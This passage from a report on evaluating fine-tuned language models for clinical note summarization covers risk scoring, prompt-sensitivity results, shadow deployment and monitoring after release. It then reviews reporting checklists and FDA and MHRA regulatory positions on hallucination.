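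For major errors, the framework then combines the possible harm with the likelihood, a method borrowed from medical device standards. Each has five levels, with harm ranging from a brief upset for one patient to the deaths of several, and likelihood from under 1% to over 90%. If a model leaves out a penicillin allergy in one of 25 notes, the likelihood is low, at 4%, but the error could kill a patient. A grid turns the two levels into a risk score, so a rare fatal error can outrank a common trivial one.

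The likelihood levels are too fine for a sample of 25 notes. An error that never occurs in the sample appears to belong in the lowest level, but its true rate could be as high as 11%, which falls in the middle level of 10 to 60%. Two of the company's researchers scored the harm. In a study of tuning, outside clinicians should score it without knowing which version of the model made the error.

### Reword the prompt and repeat the run

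Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested how much the wording of a question affects the answer. Five small open-weight models answered 600 multiple-choice or yes-no-maybe questions, each in five wordings: the original, a formal version, a plain version, the bare question, and one that told the model to answer as a practicing physician. The consistency score for a question is:

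C = number of answers that match the most common answer / 5

The answers A, B, B, B, A would score 0.6. These are the results for the 200 questions from MedQA:

| Model | Average consistency | Accuracy of the most common answer | Accuracy with the worst and best wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.70 | 48.0% | 26.5% and 48.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.78 | 49.0% | 43.5% and 47.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.89 | 40.0% | 35.0% and 39.0% |
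| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 45.0% | 34.0% and 50.5% |
| Meditron 7B, not instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 30.0% | 4.0% and 30.5% |

Prompting Phi-3 Mini to answer as a physician, instead of giving it the bare question, lowered its accuracy by 21.5 points, from 48% to 26.5%. A tuning study that used only the physician wording could therefore report a rise from 26.5% to 45%, even though the untuned model scored higher on the bare question. A fair study would fix several wordings in advance, test the tuned and untuned models with all of them, and report the worst result as well as the average.

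Consistent answers can still be wrong. Gemma 2 was the most consistent model, but on 77 of the 200 questions it gave the same wrong answer to all five wordings. A doctor who rephrased one of those questions to check the answer would become more confident in a wrong answer.

In Hariprasad's study, Llama 3.2 got its best PubMedQA score, 65.0%, with the physician wording. This contradicts Hariprasad's conclusion that the wording lowered accuracy in every model and on every question set. Developers therefore have to test their own model and prompt instead of relying on a general rule.

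The models ran with no randomness, so the experiment tested rewording but not repeated runs of the same prompt. Its short answers are also weak evidence about free text. A hospital that runs its model with some randomness should generate several notes from each test record with its normal settings. If a model invents an allergy in one run out of five, a single run will miss the error 80% of the time, and all five of five runs will miss it 33% of the time. Notes from the same record don't count as extra patients in the sample size.

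### Test the model at another hospital

A model tuned on one hospital's archive learns that hospital's abbreviations, note layouts and habits. It may hallucinate more when another hospital's records lack information that was usually present in its training notes. A study should therefore test both the tuned model, without further tuning, and the untuned model at a second hospital. Otherwise, the results can't show whether the benefit of tuning carries over.

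Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of clinical summarization. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, only two tested a model on data from another source, and only one analyzed the risks to patients. Half used data from intensive care, and 87% covered only English text.

The next step is shadow deployment, a trial run in which the model writes drafts from live records but no doctor uses them. This doesn't put patients at risk, and it can reveal problems that don't appear in a cleaned research dataset, such as notes that arrive late or scanned letters that the software can't read.

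### Keep checking after release

Even if the model stays the same, the records it receives change. The hospital may introduce new note templates, drugs or retrieval software, and any of these can raise the hallucination rate. Clinicians should therefore regularly check a random sample of drafts against the records. They need the drafts as the model wrote them, because doctors correct errors before the notes are final.

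Small monthly samples are hard to interpret. Suppose 1% of drafts contain a major hallucination and a new template raises this to 3%. Reviewers who check 50 drafts a month would find at least one major hallucination in about 40% of months before the change and 78% after. The hospital would have to combine several months of results, or review more drafts, to recognize the rise.

A retrained model is a new model, so the hospital should compare it with the version in use before releasing it. The hospital also needs new test records from time to time, because a test set used repeatedly to choose between versions gradually becomes part of model selection.

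### What guidelines and regulators require

Two recent checklists include error reporting, but neither sets an acceptable hallucination rate. Gallifant and colleagues' TRIPOD-LLM, published in January 2025, covers medical studies of language models in general. Its reporting items include the tuning procedure, the prompts and decoding settings, the types of errors in generated text, and the agreement between human assessors. The paper discusses hallucination as a risk, but the checklist has no separate item for it.

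*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, published in March 2026, covers only summarization and makes a hallucination check mandatory. Its panel agreed that studies should report both how often hallucinations occur and how they could affect patients. It also calls for a sample size calculation, usually with 80 to 90% power, and evidence that any LLM judge agrees with humans. All 11 panel members work in one country, and nobody had tried the checklist on real papers before publication. Neither checklist specifically requires a comparison with the untuned starting model, so a study could complete both without showing that tuning helped.

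Reporting rules also have little effect if researchers ignore them. In the literature review behind *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, 211 of 216 publications didn't refer to any reporting standard.

#### United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet set specific requirements for these models. Its August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect (FDA, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Comments closed on 19 October. Formal policy could take months or years, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

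The FDA's discussion paper shows which tests the agency is considering. The maker would have to evaluate the finished device, so good results for the underlying model would not be enough. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten proposed areas of testing, including repeated runs, reworded questions, false confidence and needless refusals. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers and campaigns for lighter testing before release, but its list follows the headings in the FDA's paper.

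After these tests, makers would confirm the results under more realistic conditions, such as on past patient records, in shadow deployment or in a clinical study. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options such as repeating the original tests, having clinicians review samples, and watching for a decline in performance. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) points out that sample size is still an open question.

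The paper doesn't settle which software counts as a medical device. A program that only drafts notes may fall outside the rules, in which case the hospital would have to set its own standard for hallucinations.

#### Britain

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has tested AI products with their makers in a program called AI Airlock. One case study in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* concerns hallucination and varying answers in AutoMedica's SmartGuideline. The program's second phase, which began in April 2025, included clinical note-taking, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). The program's reports are not formal guidance.

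According to the MHRA, makers of medical devices in Great Britain have been legally required since June 2025 to have a plan for monitoring each device after release, to report and investigate serious incidents, and to take corrective action. These duties apply to all medical devices. They would cover a hallucination that led to a serious incident, but only if the software counts as a medical device, and some summarization tools may not.
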